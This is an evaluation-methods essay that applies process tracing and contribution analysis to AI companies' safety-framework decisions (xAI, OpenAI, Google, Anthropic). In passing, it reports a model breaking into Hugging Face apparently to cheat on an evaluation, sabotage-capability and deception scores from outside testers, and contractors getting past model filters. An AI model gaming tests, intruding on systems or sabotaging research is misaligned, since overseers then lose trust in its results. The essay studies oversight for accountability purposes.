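Safety frameworks are recent, but governments and industries have tried similar policies before. A company that publishes a threshold and its test results opens itself to public criticism, much as a government exposes a hospital to criticism by publishing its death rates. In *Evidence and Policy and Naming and Shaming*, Pawson compared six public disclosure policies to work out when shaming might succeed.

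*Realist review*, by Pawson, Greenhalgh and colleagues, later mapped the theory behind publishing health care ratings. Someone measures performance, someone publishes the results, other people apply pressure, and the poor performers improve. The pressure could come from regulators, patients choosing another hospital, institutions that buy care, or embarrassment. But hospitals may dispute the rating, journalists may turn it into a different story, staff may work on the measured score at the expense of everything else, and the public may not care. AI companies seem especially likely to dispute ratings and to focus on the score at the expense of everything else, since a company usually writes the measure, runs the test and trains the model that takes it.

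The chemical industry has better data. Its American trade association started a program called Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India and other accidents had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt codes of practice, but each set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The program did not require outside verification of the results, and the association had expelled no one for falling short. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Most AI companies were in roughly the same position before 2026.

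King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the emissions that 3,606 American factories, belonging to about 1,500 firms, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the firms were members. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and estimated how much a factory of a given size and product type would normally emit. A factory's relative emissions were its actual emissions minus this estimate, so a factory that emitted more than expected had a positive score. They averaged the scores for each firm and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

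Members were dirtier than similar non-members, and they improved more slowly. The evidence for slower improvement is weaker. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, they no longer detected an effect in either direction, partly because this test could use only the firms that joined or left during the period. They are therefore more confident that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it. They measured only toxic emissions, so the program might have helped with worker safety or emergency planning.

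Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and they fell faster after 1990, but the program's members improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. If safety frameworks work like this, companies without one might change more than those with one, and a simple comparison of the two groups would make the frameworks look useless or harmful.

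King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can find out what each company did. They contrast the chemical program with one run by American nuclear power operators, which another researcher judged highly successful. A government regulator backed that program and once ordered a plant to shut down after the operators' association shared its assessment. But the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and much less competition, so the regulator's backing may not fully explain the program's success. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King later said more generally that self-regulation programs that work tend to have outside pressure and often use third parties to check compliance.

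### Four configurations for AI companies

These studies suggest several configurations for safety frameworks. The first in the table adapts the idea of informed outsiders, and the next two are based on how hospitals resist ratings. The last follows from the possibility that thresholds set deadlines for planning.

| Name | Context | Feature of the framework | Expected reasoning and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
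| Checkable limit | Outsiders can check the test result. | A precise threshold | Managers expect critics to notice a breach, so they hold back a model that crosses the line. If nobody can check, they release it. |
| Convenient reading | The company interprets its own framework, and a launch is close. | Wording that someone could read in two ways | Managers choose the reading that permits the launch, because the other would mean a delay or an admitted breach. |
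| Training to the test | Developers can adjust the model after seeing its score. | A limit on one score | Developers work on the score because that is the quickest way to get permission. The model passes but behaves much as before elsewhere. |
| Early warning | Scores have been rising toward the threshold for months. | A named safeguard | Staff build the safeguard in advance to avoid a late delay. The model launches on time with the safeguard in place. |

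The three disputed releases are a useful start, but the Midas Project chose them because they looked like violations, so an evaluator also needs decisions in which companies appear to have kept their commitments. Two such decisions come from the same companies.

### A precise limit that did not hold

xAI's promise not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK honesty test was one of the clearest limits any company has published. A week after publishing it in its August 2025 framework, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project. xAI's defense was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

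This case counts against the "checkable limit" configuration. The limit was a number, critics knew the score and noticed the breach, and xAI released the model anyway. Its managers apparently either did not expect much criticism or did not mind it. xAI's argument has some merit, since a test of honesty may have little relevance to a program that mostly writes code. The argument would be much more convincing if xAI had written the exception into its framework before it saw the score. An evaluator could check the August text and its drafts to see whether it did.

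xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a MASK score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" but also describes it as just below the threshold, so it must be the share of answers in which the model lied. A score that close to the limit is what one would expect if developers had trained the model to pass. It is also what one would expect if xAI had held the model back until it was honest enough, or if the score had simply landed there. An evaluator could compare earlier versions of the model on MASK and on a different honesty test. If developers had trained it to the test, its MASK score would have improved much more than the other one.

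A limit can also be stated more precisely than its test can measure. On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% would be about 1.6 percentage points, so a model that scored 49% on one set of questions could easily score 51% on another.

### Two sets of safeguards in one launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model that the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The rating led to a dispute about one group of safeguards, but OpenAI applied another group without much argument. The launch is unusually useful for comparison because the leaders, the model and the law were the same for both groups of safeguards.

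The undisputed safeguards were meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company could not be sure the model was dangerous enough for a High rating, but applied the rating as a precaution because the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one test, which simulates attacks on a network, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored its use, and required some heavy users of risky features to verify their identity. The company describes these safeguards as the product of months of work.

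That fits the "early warning" configuration. OpenAI had been making its cyber tests harder since 2025, and its Safety Advisory Group and leadership had reviewed the results of earlier models that fell short of High, so staff could anticipate that a later model would reach the threshold. But a company has other reasons to stop criminals from using its products, so an evaluator would need project plans showing that the threshold determined what staff built, or when.

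Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of launching GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against the model deceiving its developers, hiding its abilities or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI answered that a High cyber rating triggers these safeguards only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said the model had not shown. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the launch.

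Outsiders could not settle the question by testing the model, because OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgment of its own experts. The evidence in the system card is mixed. OpenAI writes that the cyber results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", while Irregular, an outside security firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks. Both can be true, since the model could have improved and still failed that test. Apollo Research, also an outside tester, scored the model's ability to sabotage AI research at 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo found that the model rarely acted deceptively, but warned that its new abilities might weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being incapable of harm, which is the kind of argument OpenAI gave for omitting the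 safeguards.

The "convenient reading" configuration predicts most of this, including the clarification that came with the launch. But OpenAI's staff may have meant the rule that way from the start and written it badly. Convenience would be a poor explanation if staff had described the two-part condition in a message from mid-2025, before they knew how GPT-5.3-Codex would score, and a much better one if the condition first came up while they were preparing the launch.

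OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model with a High cyber rating, has a section on misalignment risks and internal deployment. An evaluator could compare the safeguards in this card with those in the earlier one to see whether the company added any after the complaint. Fortune (2026) reported that experts again questioned in July whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place.

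### An update that may have been a new model

Google's case depended on what counts as a new model. On February 12, 2026, it released an update to Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for hard reasoning problems. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework, as Gallagher quotes it, calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

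The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it.

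Some of the jump in score over Gemini 3 Pro also comes from Deep Think mode, which gives a model more time to reason, rather than from the update. Comparing the update with the previous version of Deep Think would be fairer. Even then, Google would have to decide how large an increase is "material". A test of abstract puzzles also doesn't measure whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

Google's first answer fits the "convenient reading" configuration, but its second may be evidence against it. The passage Gallagher quotes requires Google to run evaluations, not to publish them. If Google ran the extra tests before February 12 because its framework called for them, it kept the commitment and the framework may have influenced the launch. If it ran them only because the Midas Project was asking questions, the tests show the influence of critics rather than of the framework. The dates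 of the tests and the instructions given to the staff who ran them would help show which happened.

### Revising the first configuration

The table sets the five decisions side by side. The fourth column refers to penalties under SB 53, in force since January 2026.

| Decision | Could outsiders check the result? | Did everyone agree that the commitment applied? | Were legal penalties available? | What happened, and what it suggests |
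|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Yes | No | No | xAI released it above the limit. This counts against "checkable limit". |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | Yes | Apparently | No | xAI released it just under the limit. This fits "training to the test" and "checkable limit" about equally. |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber safeguards | Partly | Yes | Yes | OpenAI launched with the safeguards. This fits "early warning". |
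| GPT-5.3-Codex, misalignment safeguards | No | No | Yes | OpenAI launched and said it did not need them. This fits "convenient reading". |
| Deep Think update | Partly | No | Yes | Google launched and cited earlier tests. This fits "convenient reading" unless new tests came first. |

In xAI's case, critics had the evidence but no legal penalty to threaten. In the February cases, California had a penalty but would have struggled to prove a breach. King and Lenox's informed outsiders would need both. The first configuration therefore asked for too little, and a better version would be:

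*Where outsiders can check the test result and whether the limit applies, and can impose a cost that managers take seriously, a precise limit leads managers to hold back a model that exceeds it, because they expect to be caught and penalized.*

None of the five decisions tests this version properly, because none involved a model that exceeded a clear limit under all of these conditions. SB 53's maximum penalty might also be too small to matter to a large AI company, so bad publicity or losing customers may worry managers more.

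The revised version also drops the claim that managers will ignore a limit nobody can check. OpenAI said in August 2026 that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger security controls in place (Fortune, 2026). Outsiders could not check that result, but OpenAI says it paused the work anyway. The pause came soon after the news that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Managers may have feared another accident, expected closer scrutiny from regulators, or wanted to look careful. The company's statement is not enough to tell which of these motives led to the pause.

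### When a configuration fits too easily

An evaluator who keeps adding conditions to fit each case can explain anything. For example, adding "or where the company has just had an accident" to the revised configuration would make it fit Astra as well. Suppose we compare Astra, where the company held back, with the three disputed releases, where it did not. If each answer is as random as a coin toss, any yes-or-no fact about the companies has a one in eight chance of separating Astra perfectly from the others. With ten such facts to choose from, the chance that at least one fits perfectly is about 74%, even if none had anything to do with the decisions. Combining facts would make a perfect fit even more likely.

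Anyone who followed AI news in 2026 knew about these disputes before drafting any of the four configurations, so "convenient reading" fits well partly because the outcomes were already known. An evaluator can reduce this problem by drafting configurations from one set of launches and testing them on another, chosen for its contexts without looking at the outcomes. For the revised configuration, the evaluator would list launches covered by a numerical limit and a published score, then find out what each company did.

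Evidence about people's reasoning helps more than another matching case would. If convenience explains OpenAI's reading, someone at the company probably remembers a colleague proposing that reading as a way to keep the launch date. Realist evaluators can look for this evidence in interviews by explaining their theory and asking the interviewee to correct it. Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo found that fewer than one in five studies with individual interviews used this approach. The technique is risky at an AI company because a manager who hears an unflattering theory has a reason to replace it with a more flattering one. It would be safer to describe both the convenient reading and the honest one, without saying which seems more likely, and then ask for messages from before the launch that support either.

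Suitable launches may also become harder to find. xAI has since dropped its 50% limit, so evaluators can't use its later models to test whether the threat of a penalty would have made that limit affect the company's decisions.

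## Tracing one decision step by step with process tracing

Comparing companies can suggest how safety frameworks influence managers, but an evaluator needs process tracing to show that they did so in a particular launch. Beach and Raimondo (2025), in *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, recommend working out what traces each step should have left before looking for them. If the traces are missing, the evaluator revises the theory.

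Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025 is a good decision to trace because the company's policy covered the risk and the company published a long account of what it did. Its decision to hold back the Mythos models in 2026 is a useful contrast because the policy did not require it.

### Four tests for evidence

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a safety framework delayed a launch. Process tracers sort evidence into four kinds, based on how likely the evaluator would be to find it if the framework had delayed the launch and how likely if it had not.

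A *straw in the wind* is evidence that is only a little more likely under one explanation of the decision than under the other. A press statement that credits the framework is usually this kind of evidence.

A *hoop test* looks for evidence that is almost certain to exist if the claim is true, but fairly likely to exist even if it is false. If the framework caused the delay, the launch checklist should include the missing safeguard, and a checklist without it would greatly weaken the claim. Finding it there supports the claim only slightly, because companies with frameworks routinely put safeguards on checklists.

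A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false, but may well not turn up even if the claim is true. One example is a message in which a manager refuses an earlier launch date because the policy forbids it. Most such conversations happen aloud, so the lack of a message only slightly weakens the claim.

*Doubly decisive* evidence is very likely if the claim is true and very unlikely if it is false. A full recording of the meeting where managers set the date might qualify, but outsiders almost never get one.

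Raimondo's *Process Tracing* distinguishes the middle two tests by saying that evaluators need to find hoop evidence and would love to find a smoking gun.

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a conclusion. If *C* is the claim and *E* is the evidence, then:

P(*C* given *E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* if *C*) ÷ [P(*C*) × P(*E* if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*E* if not *C*)]

The evaluator starts with P(*C*), the probability of the claim before seeing the evidence, and ends with P(*C* given *E*), its probability afterwards. Suppose the starting probability is 0.5, and the evaluator has a 0.30 chance of finding the manager's message if the claim is true and a 0.03 chance if it is false. Finding the message raises the probability to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.015), or about 0.91. The table shows the same calculation for all four tests. All the numbers are illustrative.

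| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim if the evidence turns up | Probability if a full search fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

Odds are often easier to work with. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1. The evaluator multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second. For the manager's message the ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.91.

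The ratio also shows why an evaluator shouldn't just collect evidence that fits the claim, because even evidence that fits well counts against the claim if the rival explanation predicts it better.

### The claim about Claude Opus 4 and its rival

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and used its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two sets of measures. The first centers on filters, separate language models that read both the user's messages and Opus 4's answers and block help with biological weapons. The second consists of more than 100 new security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

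The release came before SB 53 and the federal interventions of 2026, so the main rival explanations left are the leaders' own fear of a biological attack and the company's concern for its reputation.

The claim to test is that without its scaling policy, Anthropic would not have had these safeguards ready when it released Opus 4. The rival claim is that it would have had much the same safeguards ready by then anyway. Exactly one of these claims must be true, as Bayes' rule requires. The first can be true even if the policy was not the only cause. For example, leaders who feared an attack may still have needed the policy to get the work finished in time.

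If the policy did matter, it was probably because of a rule about uncertain test results. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. From then on, an unclear result was a reason to add safeguards.

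Testing did not settle whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on some related tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently in kind from anything they had tested before.

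Anthropic presented its decision as a precaution that the policy allowed. But Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, published with the release, also says the higher standard is required if the company has "not yet determined" that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold. Under that wording, releasing Opus 4 with only the old safeguards would probably have violated the policy. The company's account may understate how much the policy constrained it.

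With actors and reasons filled in, the claim becomes a chain that an evaluator can check:

1. Testers warn in early 2025 that the next model may be too close to the threshold to clear, because the policy makes them argue that each model is safely below it.
2. Managers order the safeguards before the next model is finished, because a model that testers can't clear may not launch without them.
3. Engineers build to the criteria in the standard, because the company has to show that it meets each one.
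4. Managers release Opus 4 on May 22 because the safeguards are ready, and would have waited if they weren't.

Under the rival explanation, the same people do mostly the same things for different reasons. Testers worry about an attack, managers want to prevent one, and engineers build whatever works best. The two explanations differ most at the fourth step, where a company without a policy could have launched first and added the filters a few weeks later.

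### A timeline up to the release

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic publishes a post on securing frontier models that discusses two-person approval for access to weights. | It favored this control before it had a policy. |
| September 19, 2023 | The first scaling policy takes effect. | ASL-3 becomes a commitment. |
| September 2024 | The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic's statement about hiring to meet ASL-3. | The statement predates the decision by months. |
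| October 15, 2024 | Version 2.0 requires an affirmative case that a model is far from the thresholds. | Unclear results now call for safeguards. |
| Early 2025 | Anthropic researchers publish the filtering method. | The main safeguard already exists as research. |
| February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet under ASL-2. It then decides to protect its next, most advanced model more strongly, whether or not tests show a need. | By the company's account, the decision came before the test results for Opus 4. |
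| May 14, 2025 | Version 2.2 narrows the ASL-3 security standard. | The standard becomes easier to meet eight days before the launch. |
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4 under ASL-3 and a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2. | The outcome, with a comparison on the same day |

Anthropic has not published when managers first set the launch date or when engineers began work on each safeguard. If a product schedule had included the filters since mid-2024 without mentioning ASL-3, the rival explanation would be much more plausible.

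The date of the decision to prepare also needs checking, because it comes from a report that Anthropic wrote afterwards. Anthropic says it acknowledged when it launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet that near-future models might need the stronger safeguards. An evaluator can check this claim against what the company published in February, before it knew how Opus 4 would score.

### Weighing the evidence

The 2024 statement about hiring is self-serving, but it is useful because it predates the outcome. In the 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic similarly counts acting as a "forcing function" among the policy's past successes. An evaluator should give this claim almost no extra weight, because Anthropic wrote it after the event and had already made the same point.

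In its May 2025 report, Anthropic matches its measures to every criterion in the two standards, seven for deployment and four for security. This match is a hoop test for the claim that the policy shaped the safeguards. A missing criterion would have weakened that claim, since engineers building to a list should have covered every item. But a company that built the safeguards for other reasons would still have reported the match, because it had a policy to comply with.

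Anthropic says the security standard anticipated that 5–10% of employees would need to work on security, and that 5.2% did. A company that hired until it met the requirement would tend to stop just above the minimum, but one that ignored the range could also have ended up there by chance. The figure is therefore a weak smoking gun for the standard's influence on hiring. It is weaker still because it includes people in "security-adjacent" roles, a category that could be counted broadly or narrowly.

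According to their shared system card, Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day under different safety standards. Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on the weapons tests and did not approach the threshold. We would expect this split if the policy drove the decision. But leaders worried about the risk might have made the same choice without a policy, since filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. They might also have put the filters on both models to be safe.

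Some evidence points the other way. Under the two-person approval system, an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission. Anthropic describes this as a key part of ASL-3, but it had publicly discussed the idea two months before it had a policy. The idea therefore cannot have come from the policy, although the policy may be why Anthropic finished the system by May 2025.

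The other is the change to the security standard. Before May 14, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic counts an insider as sophisticated if they have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. The company explained that this kind of misuse was more likely to come from a jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model.

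Changing the rule eight days before the launch suggests that Anthropic wanted to avoid breaking its policy. But the claim being tested is that the policy determined what Anthropic built, and the company may instead have changed the requirement to fit the safeguards. Anthropic wrote on release day that it would keep improving its defenses against "more sophisticated insider threats", so those defenses were probably unfinished. If so, Anthropic met the standard on time partly because the standard had become narrower. An evaluator would want to know whether Anthropic would have delayed Opus 4 if its board had rejected the change.

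The next table puts numbers on these judgments. Other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Evidence | Closest test | Probability if the policy was needed | Probability if the safeguards would have been ready anyway | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic said in 2024 that ASL-3 had forced it to hire faster. | Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| The measures match every criterion in the standards. | Hoop | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
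| Security staff were 5.2% of employees, just above the minimum. | Weak smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| Opus 4 got the stronger safeguards and Sonnet 4 did not. | Weak hoop | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic discussed two-person approval before it had a policy. | Straw in the wind, against the claim | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before release. | Straw in the wind, against the claim | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

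Multiplying the six ratios gives about 3.2, which makes the claim about 76% likely if the starting odds were even. But the first and third items both concern security hiring, so treating them as separate evidence probably counts one fact twice. Keeping only one of them lowers the probability to about 61%. Both figures would be lower for someone who started out more skeptical of the policy.

The public evidence therefore suggests a probability of somewhere between 60% and 75% that the policy was needed. It can't support a much stronger conclusion. Raimondo's standards for good process tracing include trustworthy sources, full access to the records, and evidence that other explanations would not also produce. But all six items come from Anthropic, and none is hard to explain without the policy.

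The policy more plausibly affected when Anthropic built the safeguards than whether it built them at all. The company already had a filtering method and, apparently, leaders who were worried about biological weapons, so it would probably have used filters eventually. But without a rule requiring safeguards before launch, managers with an unclear test result and a finished model might well have launched the model and added the filters later.

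The best evidence to look for is a message from spring 2025 in which someone suggests doing that and a colleague replies that the policy forbids it. With the smoking-gun probabilities used earlier, such a message would raise even the lower estimate from 61% to about 94%. No outsider is known to have searched for one, so the fact that none has surfaced is not evidence against the claim.

### The contractors whose chats had no filters

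The claim also assumes that the safeguards were working at release, but they weren't working for the contractor traffic that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The filters were off for eleven months on the platforms where contractors chat with the company's models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs needed to review the conversations.

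The deployment standard let Anthropic give trusted users a version of a model with weaker safeguards if it showed that other controls, such as vetting and monitoring, gave "equivalent levels of assurance". In the May 2025 report, Anthropic said it met this criterion with a system for checking organizations that wanted exemptions from the filters, but it didn't mention contractors in the section on that system. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic later wrote that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker. Nobody was monitoring the contractors' chats either, so Anthropic does not seem to have met the criterion for them.

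The tests that Anthropic cited when it launched Opus 4 would not have found the gap. Its red team and bug bounty researchers were trying to trick the filters, so they could learn how well the filters worked when they were on, but not whether they were on for everyone. Mowshowitz similarly writes in his review of the August report that if someone claimed to have beaten the filters, he would think it quite likely that they had found a way around them rather than a jailbreak.

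The gap appears to have done little harm. Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent through the platforms in those eleven months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from attempts to test the models. Staff read the 62, plus a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic also concluded that it was more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about.

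The discovery barely changes the odds between the claim and its rival, because an engineer could set a flag wrongly whatever the reason for building the filters. But it does narrow what an evaluator can attribute to the policy, which at most helped Anthropic have filters ready for its customers in May 2025. An evaluator who coded the commitment as "kept" based on the May report would have to split the entry, with one code for customers and another for contractors.

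The gap also shows that mistakes can go unnoticed despite a written standard. The trusted-user criterion covered the contractors, but nobody seems to have applied it to them for almost a year. Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, did not consider the platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed at that time from "very low" to "low".

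### Holding back Mythos without a cyber threshold

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic, the model had already found thousands of previously unknown software flaws in critical infrastructure. The company gave it to selected partners through Project Glasswing, a program for finding and fixing such flaws before attackers could use them. In the announcement, quoted on programmer Simon Willison's weblog, Anthropic said that before general release it needed better safeguards to "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", in cybersecurity and elsewhere.

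Anthropic held back a dangerous model until it had safeguards, as a safety framework is meant to ensure, but the scaling policy then in force apparently set no threshold for cyberattacks. That policy, version 3.1, had taken effect five days earlier. The thresholds listed in the July 2026 version concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, and its changelog doesn't mention adding or dropping a cyber threshold after April. The February 2026 risk report covered AI autonomy and chemical and biological weapons but had no section on cyber threats. Mowshowitz found it odd that cyber risks were still missing from the main threats in August.

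According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the decision "does not stem from" the policy's requirements. Companies like to credit their policies for cautious decisions, so this denial is strong evidence that the policy did not require the delay. Suppose the probability that Anthropic would write this was 0.02 if the policy required the delay and 0.30 if it did not. Starting from even odds, the statement alone would reduce the probability that the policy required the delay to about 6%. Anthropic might still have had a reason to deny a requirement, since acknowledging one could have bound the company to do the same with later models. But the lack of a threshold in the text also suggests that the policy did not require the delay.

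The LessWrong comment was part of an argument about what the sentence implied. The critical reading was that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release and Anthropic had to improvise. The commenter thought Anthropic meant only that a limited release could handle this specific danger, and that the policy was for other kinds. Under either reading, the policy did not require the decision.

If Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework covered cyberattacks in April 2026, it could have contributed to the delay even though the scaling policy did not. The system card for Mythos Preview reports tests relating to both the framework and the scaling policy, and Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* page lists the two side by side. Anthropic has taken the early versions of the framework offline, so an outsider would probably need a saved copy to check whether it covered cyberattacks then.

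The one thing the scaling policy did require for the Mythos launch was a published discussion of how the new model changed the analysis in Anthropic's last risk report. This requirement applies whenever Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those in the report. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critical post, argues that the company missed the deadline. If the post is right, Anthropic was late with a required document even though it voluntarily took a more burdensome precaution. A compliance score would record the late document but omit the voluntary precaution.

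Anthropic broadly did what it had said in April it would do. In June it released two configurations of a newer model. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners. The August risk report says the company held the model back until the Fable 5 safeguards were ready, according to ai.rud.is. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) counts it among the company's contradictions that it withheld its most powerful model and then "released that model anyway". That is a little unfair, because the public got a newer model with safeguards.

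Access during the delay was slightly wider than Anthropic had intended. A few contractors used a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes, as The Next Web reported.

### What restraint outside the policy implies

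The Mythos decision makes it harder to credit the policy for other cautious decisions at Anthropic. If the company would hold back a model in 2026 with no threshold requiring it, it might also have built filters in 2025 without one. An evaluator can add this to the Opus 4 case as a seventh piece of evidence. Suppose the probability of such restraint is 0.60 at a company that would have had the ASL-3 safeguards ready anyway, and 0.45 at one that needed its policy to get them ready. The estimate for Opus 4 then falls from 61–76% to 54–70%.

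The reduction is small because commercial interest or a shortage of computing power could also explain the Mythos delay. By then the company also had more money and a larger lead over its rivals, so waiting was easier.

The policy may also have helped indirectly. The release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 resembles what the ASL-3 standard had called for a year earlier, with filters for the public and exemptions for trusted users. If the team that built the biological filters also built the cyber ones, the policy had given Anthropic some of the tools and staff that made a staged release practical. An evaluator could check this in project plans and staff records. Until it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic also kept a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. If cyberattacks were on that list, staff may already have been planning for them when Anthropic dropped the commitment.

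Mowshowitz expects companies to treat a clearly risky model as though it had crossed a threshold even when it technically hasn't, and Mythos fits this prediction. He also expects them to find a way around a threshold when the model that crosses it seems harmless. If he is right in general, the judgment of the people in charge is a better predictor of a company's decisions than the text of its framework.

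That is reassuring only while their judgment is good. Anthropic could have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026 without breaking any threshold in its scaling policy, and critics would have had no written limit to hold it to. The closest thing to a commitment was Anthropic's statement in the announcement that wider release depended on better safeguards. An evaluator should save such statements as carefully as the frameworks, because they are also dated promises that outsiders can check. But a company can drop a promise made in an announcement without going through its board or noting it in a changelog.

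## Weighing several causes with contribution analysis

Process tracing is easiest when an evaluator can compare two claims that can't both be true. But a decision often has several causes, and contribution analysis is a way to sort out which ones mattered.

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks. The scaling policy may have contributed, since the company had declared its automated-research threshold met twenty days earlier. Other factors could also have contributed: Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, OpenAI had paused some of its own training, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public.

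### What a contribution claim says

Contribution analysis came out of the Canadian auditor general's office in the 1990s, according to the European Commission's *Theory-Based Evaluation*. It was a response to a common mistake among evaluators, who would find that a program's goal had been met and assume that the program was the cause.

"The framework contributed to this decision" is a weaker claim than "the framework caused it". *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne) uses "causal package" for a set of causes that together are enough to produce an outcome. A framework contributes if it is an essential part of the package. Philosophers call this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient set.

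Suppose tests can't rule out that a model is dangerous, the company's policy forbids launching such a model without a filter, and the filter isn't finished. Together these facts are enough to delay the launch. The policy alone isn't enough, because a reassuring test result or a finished filter would let the launch go ahead. But the other two facts aren't enough without the policy, because managers could then launch anyway. The combination isn't necessary for a delay, since a shortage of chips could also cause one.

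Now suppose there was also a chip shortage that would have delayed the model for just as long. The policy still helped delay the launch, but the date would have been the same without it. An evaluator should therefore report both whether the framework was a necessary part of the causes that operated and whether another set of causes would have produced the same result anyway.

John Mayne, who developed the method's standard steps, sets four conditions for a credible claim: a plausible theory of change, activities carried out as planned, evidence for each link, and an account of other influences.

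### The six steps

| Step | What the evaluator does | In the case of the November delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set out the question | Define the decision, list other likely causes and decide how confident the answer has to be. | Did the scaling policy help bring about the later start? |
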